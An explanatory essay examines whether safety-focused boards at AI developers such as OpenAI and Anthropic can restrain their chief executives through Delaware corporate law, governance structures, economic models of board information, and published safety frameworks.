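# Whether a safety-focused board can restrain a company's chief executive through guardrails, budgets and release vetoes

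## What a board can order a chief executive to do

A board of directors holds legal authority over a company and appoints its chief executive, who runs it from day to day. In most companies, the directors' main concern is the owners' money. Several companies that build advanced AI also expect their directors to keep the chief executive within safety limits, even when those limits reduce revenue. The best-known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

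OpenAI's directors tested their power in November 2023 by dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back in the job within days. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, written the week Anthropic first sold shares to the public, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked who at such a company "actually gets to say no" when profit and safety collide. Formally, the board does, but its power depends first on what the law lets directors order and on who can remove them.

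### Directors, officers and the last word

Directors act as a group, by majority vote, and most of them have other jobs. Officers are the full-time executives, such as the chief executive and the finance chief. One person can be both a director and an officer. Altman is a director of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a director of Anthropic, so each sits on the board that judges him.

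Both companies are Delaware corporations. Paragraph (a) of the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* requires a corporation's business and affairs to be managed "by or under the direction of a board of directors", unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Every American state has an equivalent rule, according to Open Casebook, a free library of law-school textbooks.

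The words "under the direction of" allow the board to delegate. A dozen part-time directors cannot run a company, so they choose officers, give the chief executive broad authority over daily business, and oversee their work. The directors can still narrow the chief executive's authority, attach conditions to it or take it back by majority vote. Shareholders can elect and remove directors, but they cannot instruct the chief executive or overrule the board on a product. Giving the board the final say seems better than the alternatives, because thousands of shareholders are too scattered to supervise a manager, and a manager with the final say would answer to nobody.

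Because directors hold this authority on behalf of others, they owe fiduciary duties of loyalty and care. Loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and not for themselves, and care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide to its corporate law, explains that under the business judgment rule a court will not second-guess a decision that unconflicted directors made carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out badly. The statute also protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them. A court is therefore unlikely to penalize a board for holding back a profitable product, or for releasing it after reading the chief executive's report critically.

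### From a question to a dismissal

Between doing nothing and firing the chief executive, a board has a range of instruments. OpenAI offers examples of nearly all of them, because it had to write them down. When it reorganised in October 2025 it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what it accepted in return. From mildest to strongest, a board can:

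1. Ask for information. Directors can demand reports, question staff or send an observer. At OpenAI the director who chairs the safety committee may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives whatever that board receives.
2. Set rules. A rule that the board fixes in advance, limiting what the chief executive may do or setting conditions for doing it, is a guardrail. OpenAI's business also cannot rewrite its own governance guidelines without written approval from the nonprofit that controls it.
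3. Approve budgets. The board can refuse a spending plan, or earmark a share of money, computing power or staff for one purpose. The nearest thing in the memorandum is a duty on the business to supply the nonprofit, free of charge, with the staff, models and research it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about how much that is, the nonprofit's board decides.
4. Reserve decisions. A reserved matter is one on which management may not act without approval. OpenAI's list includes changing the company's mission, selling its material assets and creating new shares that carry a vote on directors.
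5. Block a release. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a model even where the company's own risk thresholds would let it out.
6. Change pay. Directors set the chief executive's salary, bonus and share awards, and can tie them to safety. OpenAI's business must leave pay to a committee made up only of independent directors.
7. Dismiss the chief executive. Delaware's guide counts the hiring and firing of executives among a board's ordinary business decisions.

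These measures are listed by severity, which is a poor guide to their usefulness. Changing pay is one of the more severe measures, but it probably has little influence on a founder. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's co-founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares and have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes. A bonus would probably not change such a person's mind about a model. Timing also matters, because rules, budgets and reserved decisions shape a plan before it is carried out, whereas a pay cut or a dismissal usually comes after the product is out.

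A board with no written veto over releases can still order the chief executive to stop one, because its general authority covers everything the company does. But the directors must learn of the release, call a vote and win it, while the launch goes ahead on schedule. If releases are a reserved matter, none can go ahead until the board approves it. Anthropic appears to rely on the board's general authority. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he could not recall any explicit mandate in Anthropic's share-sale prospectus for management to defer to the board on such questions.

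### Whom the directors serve

Boards with identical powers may owe duties to different people. Directors of an ordinary company owe loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders. They can justify heavy spending on safety on the grounds that lawsuits and disasters also hurt stockholders, and the business judgment rule gives them wide latitude to do so. Their legal position is weak only if they admit to sacrificing stockholders' interests to benefit others.

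David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in 2026 as a paid expert for Elon Musk in his suit against OpenAI. He said that nonprofit directors owe fidelity to the mission as well as care and loyalty, that they oversee the officers but do not manage, and that they may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local Californian news site. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May, Fortune (2026) reported, but Schizer's outline of directors' duties is conventional and did not depend on the facts in dispute. Because a nonprofit has no shareholders who could sue over a neglected mission, the state has to enforce it. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI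 recapitalization* (2025).

The public benefit corporation lies between the two. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a public purpose named in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gives that purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The duty to balance does not fix how much weight each of the three gets, so a board could put safety first in one quarter and revenue first in the next and comply both times. When Anthropic announced the trust that elects most of its directors, it conceded that this corporate form makes such balancing lawful but does not make directors accountable to the public.

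OpenAI's business is now also a public benefit corporation, with a stricter clause. On safety and security issues, its directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), campaigners who had opposed the reorganisation welcomed the clause as a critical requirement, but regretted that it does not explicitly cover other decisions in which money and mission can conflict, such as lobbying.

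### Who can replace the board

A duty to put safety first has little effect if someone with other priorities can remove the directors who take it seriously. The AI companies differ a good deal in who can remove directors.

Until October 2025, OpenAI's directors were about as free as directors can be. They sat on the board of a nonprofit, chose their own successors and controlled the for-profit subsidiary that ran the business. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in that subsidiary but had no seat on the board. Investors could not vote the directors out, and the directors owed them no duty to earn a return, as Confino (2023) set out in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. The board could therefore use every instrument on the list, including dismissal, and nobody had a legal right to reverse its decision. But the investors had the money and computing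 power that OpenAI needed to operate.

The reorganisation put a second board between the nonprofit and the business. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the new company, OpenAI Group, and those directors oversee the chief executive. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company's shares at the start, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of stock, Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint directors, rather than from its 26% stake. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, pointed out that the Foundation would keep this control even if it sold the whole stake.

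Other shareholders gained one power, which is to remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain. At the October 2025 stakes, if the Foundation voted its shares against a removal, about nine-tenths of all the remaining shares would have to favour it.

OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit remains in control. Not For Private Gain called the change a significant downgrade from the old arrangement, in which the nonprofit managed the business. The nonprofit still appoints the company's directors, has approval rights over safety and security, and can refuse the reserved matters listed above, such as a change of mission or a sale of material assets. Ordinary business decisions now belong to the company's own board. Two Harvard legal scholars, Fried and Reiter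 (2026), worry about the opposite danger, arguing in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that OpenAI's directors can still override investors almost at will. The evidence supports both judgements, since the nonprofit directs less of the business than it did and investors can do little to stop the nonprofit. The overlap between the two boards weakens the new arrangement more than either point. In October 2026, the *OpenAI Report Card* counted only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who did not also sit on the company's board, so most of the Foundation's directors are reviewing themselves when they review the company's directors.

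Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, elects four of its seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. The founders cannot remove the trust's four directors without cause, because Delaware law gives that power only to the class of stock that elected them. Those four, if united, could therefore dismiss Amodei against the founders' wishes. But a large enough supermajority of stockholders can dissolve the trust, which is why Fried and Reiter describe its directors as only partly insulated from investors.

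The trust's majority also depends on all four of its seats being filled. Shortly before the share sale one was empty, which left three directors from the trust and three others. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that, under the certificate then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. Amodei would presumably have a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but might well not have one in a vote on whether to delay a model.

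Meta has no such counterweight. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, holds a majority of the votes through shares that carry extra votes. Meta's directors have the usual powers, including the power to dismiss him. But in Delaware, and usually elsewhere, whoever holds most of the votes can generally remove directors without giving a reason, and a new board could reverse the dismissal. Directors in that position can question, advise and resign in public, but anything stronger works only as long as the founder tolerates it. This arrangement is spreading. Of 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg took from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Founders can also have control without owning much of the company. Amodei held only about 2% of Anthropic when The Next Web reported on the plan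 to give its founders extra votes, in *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

### What would count as restraint

Here, a safety-focused board is one whose directors have a duty or mandate to put safety ahead of returns in at least some decisions. OpenAI's two boards meet this definition on safety and security issues, where the company's certificate requires them to put safety first. Anthropic's board meets it more loosely, because its directors have a duty to balance competing interests and a trust picks directors with the public purpose in mind. Meta's board does not meet it. A board can meet the definition even if its directors lack AI expertise or courage.

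Such a board restrains a chief executive when the executive acts differently than they would have without it. No one can observe what the executive would have done otherwise, so it is easy to overestimate or underestimate the board's influence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The absence of visible vetoes is weaker evidence than that suggests, because a chief executive who expects a refusal may never bring the plan to the board. In that case, a strong board's minutes would look the same as a passive board's. But Weissman is right to put the burden of proof on those who say the control is real, who should be able to name a decision it changed.

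The opposite mistake is to credit the board with an executive's own caution. In February 2026 Anthropic resisted demands from the US Department of Defense at considerable commercial risk. An essay on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, attributed the stand to "leadership conviction, not corporate form". If that is right, we can learn something about Anthropic's leaders from the episode, but very little about its board.

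A board can change what an executive does without improving safety, and can even end up further from its goal. Fried and Reiter accept the usual worry that mission-minded directors will do too little, but add that they may also do too much and defeat their own purpose. Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors tried to end sales in Israel in 2021. Unilever, the parent company, responded by giving the Israeli licensee what it needed to keep selling there permanently.

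The best evidence that a board had restrained its chief executive would be a dated plan, an objection from the directors, and a different outcome that the chief executive had not already chosen. Companies seldom publish such evidence. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it has to disclose so little. Any account of what OpenAI's board could do therefore relies heavily on sworn testimony from the OpenAI litigation.

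## The right to decide and the information needed to decide

Directors of an AI company, like outsiders, have trouble learning what goes on inside it. They meet a few times a year, and much of what they know about a new model comes from the people who want to release it. A board can have full legal authority over a decision and still approve whatever the chief executive proposes, because it knows too little to prefer anything else. Two economic models, both developed for ordinary companies, explain when this happens and why a stricter board may not prevent it.

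### A board that approves what it cannot judge

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, actual control over a decision. A board with formal authority can always reverse the executive's choice, but it will not want to if the executive knows much more than the board does and their aims are close enough.

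People inside a company may disagree about who has real authority. *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles* (Adams, 2009) surveyed the directors and chief executives of Sweden's listed companies. The directors tended to say that the board made the final decisions on strategy and put management last, behind the largest shareholder, while the chief executives put themselves first.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a board and an executive face several possible projects that look identical until someone investigates. Some would do harm, so neither side would pick one blindly. The board has probability E of learning what each project is worth, and the executive has probability e. Either can raise its probability by working harder, but each further increase takes more effort. The board's favourite project is worth B to it. The executive also has a favourite, perhaps because it brings prestige or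 is easier to carry out. In the simplest version, the two favourites are the same with probability α. Otherwise, the executive's favourite is worth nothing to the board.

A board that knows the projects picks its own favourite. If only the executive knows, the executive proposes a project and the board agrees to it. If neither knows, nothing happens. The board's expected payoff is therefore:

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of becoming informed

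E·B covers the cases in which the directors have informed themselves and get what they want. (1 − E)·e is the probability that the executive is informed and the board is not, and α·B is the average value to the board of a project it accepts on trust. The cost is mainly directors' time and attention, and it rises steeply as E approaches 1.

Suppose the board is informed with probability E = 0.2 and the executive with probability e = 0.9. The board makes an informed choice in 20% of cases. In another 72% (0.8 × 0.9), the executive's choice prevails, although the board holds every legal right to decide. In the other 8%, neither knows enough to act. How much this should worry the board depends on α, the probability that the executive's preferred choice is also the board's. If α is 0.9, about 7% of all decisions differ from what an informed board would have chosen. If α is 0.5, 36% do.

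Even then, the board would openly overrule the executive in only 9% of cases (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5), so its minutes would mostly record agreement. Besides counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, Aghion and Tirole suggest finding out whose favour people in the organisation seek.

### What closer scrutiny costs

Suppose the directors work harder and E rises to 0.6. If the executive's effort stayed the same, the executive's choice would prevail in 36% of cases instead of 72%. But the executive now has less reason to find things out, because what they learn determines the outcome only when the board doesn't know it. In the model, the executive keeps working until the burden of a little more effort equals the expected reward, (1 − E)·b, where b is the executive's private benefit from getting their favourite option. Raising E from 0.2 to 0.6 halves that reward. If we assume for simplicity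 that the burden of each extra bit of effort rises in proportion to the effort already made, e also halves, to 0.45.

| | E = 0.2, e = 0.9 | E = 0.6, e still 0.9 | E = 0.6, e falls to 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board makes an informed choice | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Executive's choice prevails | 72% | 36% | 18% |
| Nobody knows enough to act | 8% | 4% | 22% |
| Value to the board if α = 0.5 | 56 | 78 | 69 |
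| Value to the board if α = 0.9 | 85 | 92 | 76 |

The values take B as 100 and leave out the cost of becoming informed. Closer scrutiny benefits a board whose aims match the executive's only half the time, even after the executive responds by putting in less effort, but it harms a board that nearly always agrees with the executive. The board breaks even when their aims match about 74% of the time (α ≈ 0.74).

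The board's incentive to investigate follows the same logic. A small increase in E is worth (1 − α·e)·B, which at e = 0.9 is 55 if α is 0.5 and 19 if α is 0.9. Directors who trust the executive will therefore investigate less, which is sensible if their trust is justified. But this assumes that the board knows α. Real directors have to estimate it, partly from what the executive tells them, and investigating less makes them less likely to discover a mistake in their estimate.

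A safety-focused board probably shouldn't mind the lost initiative much if it only means that the executive explores fewer risky products. It should mind if the executive also puts less work into finding dangers or safer ways to build the same product. Aghion and Tirole limit the effect to open-ended choices. Where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement, more checking simply improves behaviour.

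*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) tested the model in a laboratory by having pairs of people play a version of it for money. The model's main predictions about how behaviour changes with the payoffs held up well. However, 30% to 50% of the subordinates made no effort, although a little effort cost almost nothing and nearly always paid off. A founder with a fortune at stake seems unlikely to give up so easily, so the experiment may overstate how much oversight would discourage a chief executive.

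### When the board can say no without knowing more

The uninformed board in the example approves the executive's project because, on average, it leaves the board better off than no project would. This assumption often doesn't fit safety decisions. Aghion and Tirole relax it in a footnote, where one of the serious projects would leave the board worse off than doing nothing. A board that cannot identify the harmful project can still withhold approval until the executive shows that the proposal is not that project.

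This works only with evidence that the other side can check, which economists call hard information. A safety test that someone else can rerun is fairly hard information, while an executive's assurance that the research team is comfortable with a launch is soft. With hard information, directors only need to know enough to judge whether the evidence rules out a particular danger. That is much easier for part-time directors than choosing among models, though still not trivial.

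The model gives another reason to make such decisions reserved matters. If the executive can start without approval, the board steps in only when the expected harm exceeds the loss from stopping, so the executive decides everything of middling importance.

### Why a stricter board may know less

So far E has depended on the directors' own work, but the executive can make that work easier or harder. In Aghion and Tirole's model, when the board has formal authority, the executive volunteers information only if the board's favourite project is worth more than e times as much to the executive as the executive's own favourite. If e is 0.9, it must be worth more than 90% as much. Otherwise the executive does better by keeping the directors uninformed.

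Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, built a whole model around this problem. Their board does two jobs. It advises the chief executive, who welcomes advice because it improves the result and leaves the decision alone. It also monitors, which in the model means that it sometimes imposes its own project, and the executive dislikes this. The board does both jobs better when the executive shares what they know. A more independent board finds it easier to interfere, so the same disclosure leads to more interference. The executive therefore discloses only if:

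value of better advice ≥ rise in the chance of being overruled × net cost of being overruled

An executive deciding whether to disclose weighs the greater risk of being overruled against the benefit of a better-informed board, since even an executive who hates interference would rather it came from a board that understood the matter. Suppose, for illustration, that better advice is worth 6 to the executive and being overruled is a loss of 20. With a friendly board, disclosure raises the chance of being overruled by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of 2, so the executive discloses. With a strict board, it raises the chance by 40 points, an expected loss of 8, so the executive keeps quiet. Past a certain level of board independence, disclosure stops.

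The best board for the owners depends on how much the executive cares about control. If the executive cares little, the owners can have a fully independent board that still hears everything. If the executive cares more, they may do best with a board just friendly enough that the executive keeps sharing information. If the executive cares a great deal, only a very docile board would get that information, and the owners prefer a strict board that knows less. But a strict board is never the better choice in this last case if it can learn almost nothing on its own.

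Using company data, Adams (2012), in *The Dual Role of Corporate Boards as Advisors and Monitors of Management*, found that monitoring first falls and then rises as executives' ownership and tenure increase. The theory predicts this pattern if ownership and tenure reflect attachment to control. This is modest support, since long-serving executives with large stakes differ from others in many ways.

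Good evidence supports the premise that executives value control for its own sake. In the experiment by Fehr and colleagues, people gave up their right to decide in only about 40% of the cases in which doing so would have earned them more. Those who gave it up and were then overruled were less willing to give it up again. Founders who keep extra votes after selling most of their company seem to value control in a similar way.

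It is less clear whether executives want the board's advice enough to share information in return. Among the 502 directors who answered Adams's survey, those whom the chief executive often consulted were more likely to say that management gave them enough information, though executives may simply consult the directors who already know the most. Directors who saw themselves mainly as monitors took less part in discussions. The average director agreed that management provided sufficient information (4.8 on a scale of 1 to 6), but directors cannot take into account facts that never reached them. At an AI company, a director who knows Washington can help with regulators, but few outside directors can tell a research chief how to train a model. The chief executive therefore has least to gain from openness about the technical matters that a safety-focused board most needs to understand.

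The advice premise has another weakness, probably the most serious one for a safety-focused board. The executive in the model knows that the board may slant its advice to steer the decision. The advice is still useful if their aims are close, but it becomes worthless if they are far apart, and a friendlier board then no longer leads an executive who values control to disclose more. Friendliness therefore works best where safety and revenue seldom conflict, which is where the board needs it least. The owners cannot fix this by choosing directors who share the executive's aims. Adams and Ferreira show that such directors give better advice but monitor less, and choose worse projects when they do take control.

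Independent directors may not interfere more than other directors. *Corporate directors' implicit theories of the roles and duties of boards* (Boivie, Withers and colleagues, 2021) found that directors see their role as a form of service, which makes them very unwilling to tolerate conflict in the boardroom. If so, a board that looks strict on paper may be fairly friendly in practice. The chief executive then has less reason to hide information from the board, but the board is also less likely to act on what it learns.

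The premise that directors depend on inside information is the one best supported by evidence from real companies. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) studied companies that new regulations had forced to add outside directors, which largely avoids the usual problem that companies change their boards because of how they are performing. Outsiders improved performance where information about the company was easy to acquire and worsened it where information was hard to acquire. The study was not about safety, but a developer of frontier AI, with its secrecy and technical complexity, surely belongs in the second group.

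### Whether a board can compel disclosure

Although the board employs the chief executive and can demand the facts, Adams and Ferreira give two reasons why a contract that punishes an executive for withholding information may fail. Part-time directors may not know what to ask for. And if the executive sometimes has nothing to report, a board that punishes silence will often punish an executive who is hiding nothing.

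Mandatory disclosure works better for financial accounts. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial statements. Adams and Ferreira expected such rules to narrow the gap between what managers and directors know, and so to make friendly boards less necessary. They also warned that adding independent directors without improving access to information would not be enough. These rules suit accounts because accounts have a standard form, appear on a schedule and go to an outside auditor. Similar rules could cover results of tests for dangerous capabilities, records of computing use and logs of security incidents, but not a researcher's unwritten doubt about whether a test measured the right thing. The board can require a report on every release, but unless it specifies the contents, the executive decides what to include.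 OpenAI's directors said they dismissed Altman in 2023 for lack of candour, and a duty to report would not by itself have settled what he should have told them.

Another remedy is to give advice and monitoring to separate bodies, as Germany does with its two-tier boards. In the model, the executive then speaks freely to the advisers, and the monitors rely on what they can find out themselves. Owners do better with this arrangement when the executive is strongly attached to control, but only if the advisers do not pass on what they hear. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) does not meet this condition because its chair sees what the company's board sees, so a chief executive who confides in the board also informs the SSC. This helps the SSC while the executive keeps talking, but it also gives the executive a reason to withhold information again.

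Evidence on committees points the same way, though not conclusively. *Death by committee?* (Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin, 2021) found that committees made up entirely of outside directors held 25% of all directors' meetings in 1996 and 45% by 2010. UNSW BusinessThink's *Do board committees hinder decision-making?* reports that where these committees were more active, companies were worth less and investors reacted worse to their acquisitions. This is consistent with insiders withholding information, but troubled companies may also give their committees more to do. In a survey of the field, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach cautioned that many such studies mix the effects of how a company chooses its directors with the effects of what those directors do.

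### A part-time board at a technical company

Aghion and Tirole's model implies that a board of this kind is unlikely to be well informed (a low E) and its executive likely to be (a high e), so the executive holds most of the real authority. Three features of the board's job lower E further. Directors with many matters to cover can study each one less. If several directors share the benefit of a good decision, each has less reason to do the reading, unless the subject is so demanding that many partial efforts beat one thorough one. And a board that can investigate only after a proposal arrives is more likely to approve it unchecked when the product will soon be obsolete, as most AI models will be. Aghion and Tirole add, without modeling it formally, that an executive whose project the board would dislike may submit it late, so directors should treat a late proposal as a warning.

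Directors can raise E without the executive's help. *Director Kitchen Cabinets*, a research note based on a survey of directors, describes how they regularly consult their own networks of trusted advisers. These advisers can explain what a test of dangerous capabilities should include, but they cannot provide the results of this company's test, and confidentiality limits what a director can show them. The board needs its own access to the company's data and staff to get those results.

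A board can also limit what it asks to control. Aghion and Tirole describe a superior who builds a reputation for overruling subordinates only on important matters, which preserves their initiative elsewhere. If a board left pricing and product design alone and reliably stepped in on a short list of dangers, the executive would have less to fear from discussing other matters with it. The executive would still have a motive to conceal the dangers, so the board would have to insist on evidence about them that it could check.

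Both models assume that once an informed board decides, the company obeys. In practice, overruling a chief executive can be a drastic step. Adams and Ferreira quote the management scholar Joseph Bower, who said that doing it by a formal vote is "tantamount to firing the CEO". Employees may side with the executive and threaten to leave, and investors may threaten to withhold money or computing power. A board that knows what it wants and has the right to order it can then still lose, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Employees can also help the board, since one who takes a concern to the directors raises E without any effort on the directors' part.

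In Aghion and Tirole's model, doing nothing is worth exactly zero, but competitors can change that value. If a rival would release a similar AI model anyway, the company may lose its position by holding back and prevent little harm, and a board that believes this will approve projects it would otherwise refuse. The executive usually knows more than the directors about how close the rivals are, so the board also depends on the person it is supposed to restrain for this judgement.

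## Guardrails: rules set before the decision arises

A board that settles its answer in advance does not have to work out, in the week of a launch, whether the chief executive is right about the risks or the rivals. That is the main attraction of a guardrail. Every such rule has five parts:

1. The trigger: the event or test result that brings the rule into force.
2. The required action: what the company must then do or stop doing.
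3. The judge: whoever decides whether the trigger has occurred.
4. Exceptions: whoever may excuse the company from the action.
5. Amendments: whoever may rewrite the rule.

Whether a rule restrains a chief executive depends on who interprets it, who can grant exceptions and who can change it. Suppose a company may not sell any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until outside testers have tried and failed to get that help from it. The rule is strict about when it applies and what it requires. But if the chief executive decides what counts as help, can waive the testing when a rival is close, and can rewrite the rule the night before a launch, the rule only describes what the chief executive currently intends.

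Companies' published safety policies tend to include rules of this kind in some form. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists elements the policies share, including conditions for halting development, oversight mechanisms and procedures for updating the policies.

### Goals, pledges and approvals

Some commitments look like guardrails but don't require the company to stop anything if it misses them. One example is Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of planned improvements in security, alignment and related work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the items as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". If Anthropic misses one, it only has to report the miss.

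A pledge can demand more of a company than a goal does without being a rule. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei said the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The delay is real restraint, but no trigger required it, and Anthropic can presumably end it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes such steps as voluntary and unilateral, and Amodei hopes to formalise them over time. One step already close to a guardrail is a planned trial of a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a significantly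 more powerful model to help build the next one. Amodei wants legislation to set a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

When releases are reserved for the board, directors decide each one separately, using what they know at the time. A guardrail settles part of the question earlier, before anyone has a launch date to protect. A company can combine the two by setting a trigger that sends the decision to the board, as Anthropic does in one situation.

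### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In biology, the "High" threshold means giving a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. A model reaches "Critical" if it introduces a new kind of danger, such as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

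A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. For a Critical model, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Management can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Management also decides on amendments, after a recommendation from the group. The board's safety committee, the SSC, can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse decisions.

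The chief executive therefore has the final say within management on judging compliance with the guardrails, excusing departures from them and amending them. The board can reverse these decisions, but it faces the same problem as in the previous section, that directors will reverse a decision only if they learn enough about it to want to.

Another clause allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in an area where another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) described this as a willingness to consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause is slightly narrower, because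 it lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards but still requires it to have them. Still, it lets one reckless competitor lower the standard, and the executives who assess that competitor are the ones who want to launch.

Fortune also noted that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. That limit seems to have applied to models with their safeguards switched on, because OpenAI's list of changes includes dropping the "flawed approach" of repeating the capability tests on a safeguarded model. If so, OpenAI could already have released a powerful model if its safeguards lowered its score enough. But a director could check the result of a repeated test, whereas the advisory group now judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI may be right that the old test was a poor one, but it was easier for an outsider to use when trying to hold management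 to the rule.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's board has more say over the rules than over particular models. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report, which sets out the dangers of its models, the safeguards, and why it believes the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or release as a result. They then send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with the report and any internal criticism. Anthropic does not write a Risk Report for every release, but it must publish a separate analysis for a significantly more capable model. The policy doesn't require the directors to approve that analysis either.

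The exception concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk. The company might conclude that AI poses a high risk to the world, but that its own models add little to the risk from everyone else's. If that argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists this requirement among the policy's additional oversight commitments.

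The weak point is that the vote depends on whether the argument played a major role, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls about how to interpret the policy. An executive who wanted to avoid the vote could have the report justify the decision on other grounds. Directors could object when they saw the finished report, and since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review of it and approve the reviewers, but both checks come after the decision has been taken.

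| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches High or Critical capability in one of three areas | A scheduled Risk Report; for a compulsory delay, a model that can automate AI research, plus evidence about competitors |
| Required action | High: adequate safeguards before release. Critical: halt development until safeguards are specified | Publish the risks and justify them; delay in two scenarios |
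| Judge | Advisory group recommends; chief executive or delegate decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Exceptions | Chief executive or delegate can accept remaining risk; board can reverse | Board and trust must approve a case that relies heavily on marginal risk |
| Amendments | Advisory group recommends; chief executive or delegate decides; board can reverse | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; board approves in consultation with the trust |

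OpenAI's provision on competitors requires it to stay more protective than the rival, but management can apply the provision on its own. Anthropic's executives need the consent of two bodies they do not formally control before applying their company's provision, which does not require Anthropic to stay more protective than the rival.

### Whether the promises to stop became weaker

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy retained a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and moved much of the old commitment into the recommendations. Anthropic describes a collective action problem in which, if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace and the careful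 one will lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic still commits to delay in two scenarios. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace Anthropic's research staff or double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it must delay until it matches them.

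Neither covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or secretive, which seems the most likely situation and the most dangerous. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. In July 2026 it also clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools were dramatically speeding up research but other factors kept overall progress from accelerating. That definition is defensible because Anthropic wants to detect runaway acceleration, but it means that a model could do a great deal of the company's research without triggering the commitment.

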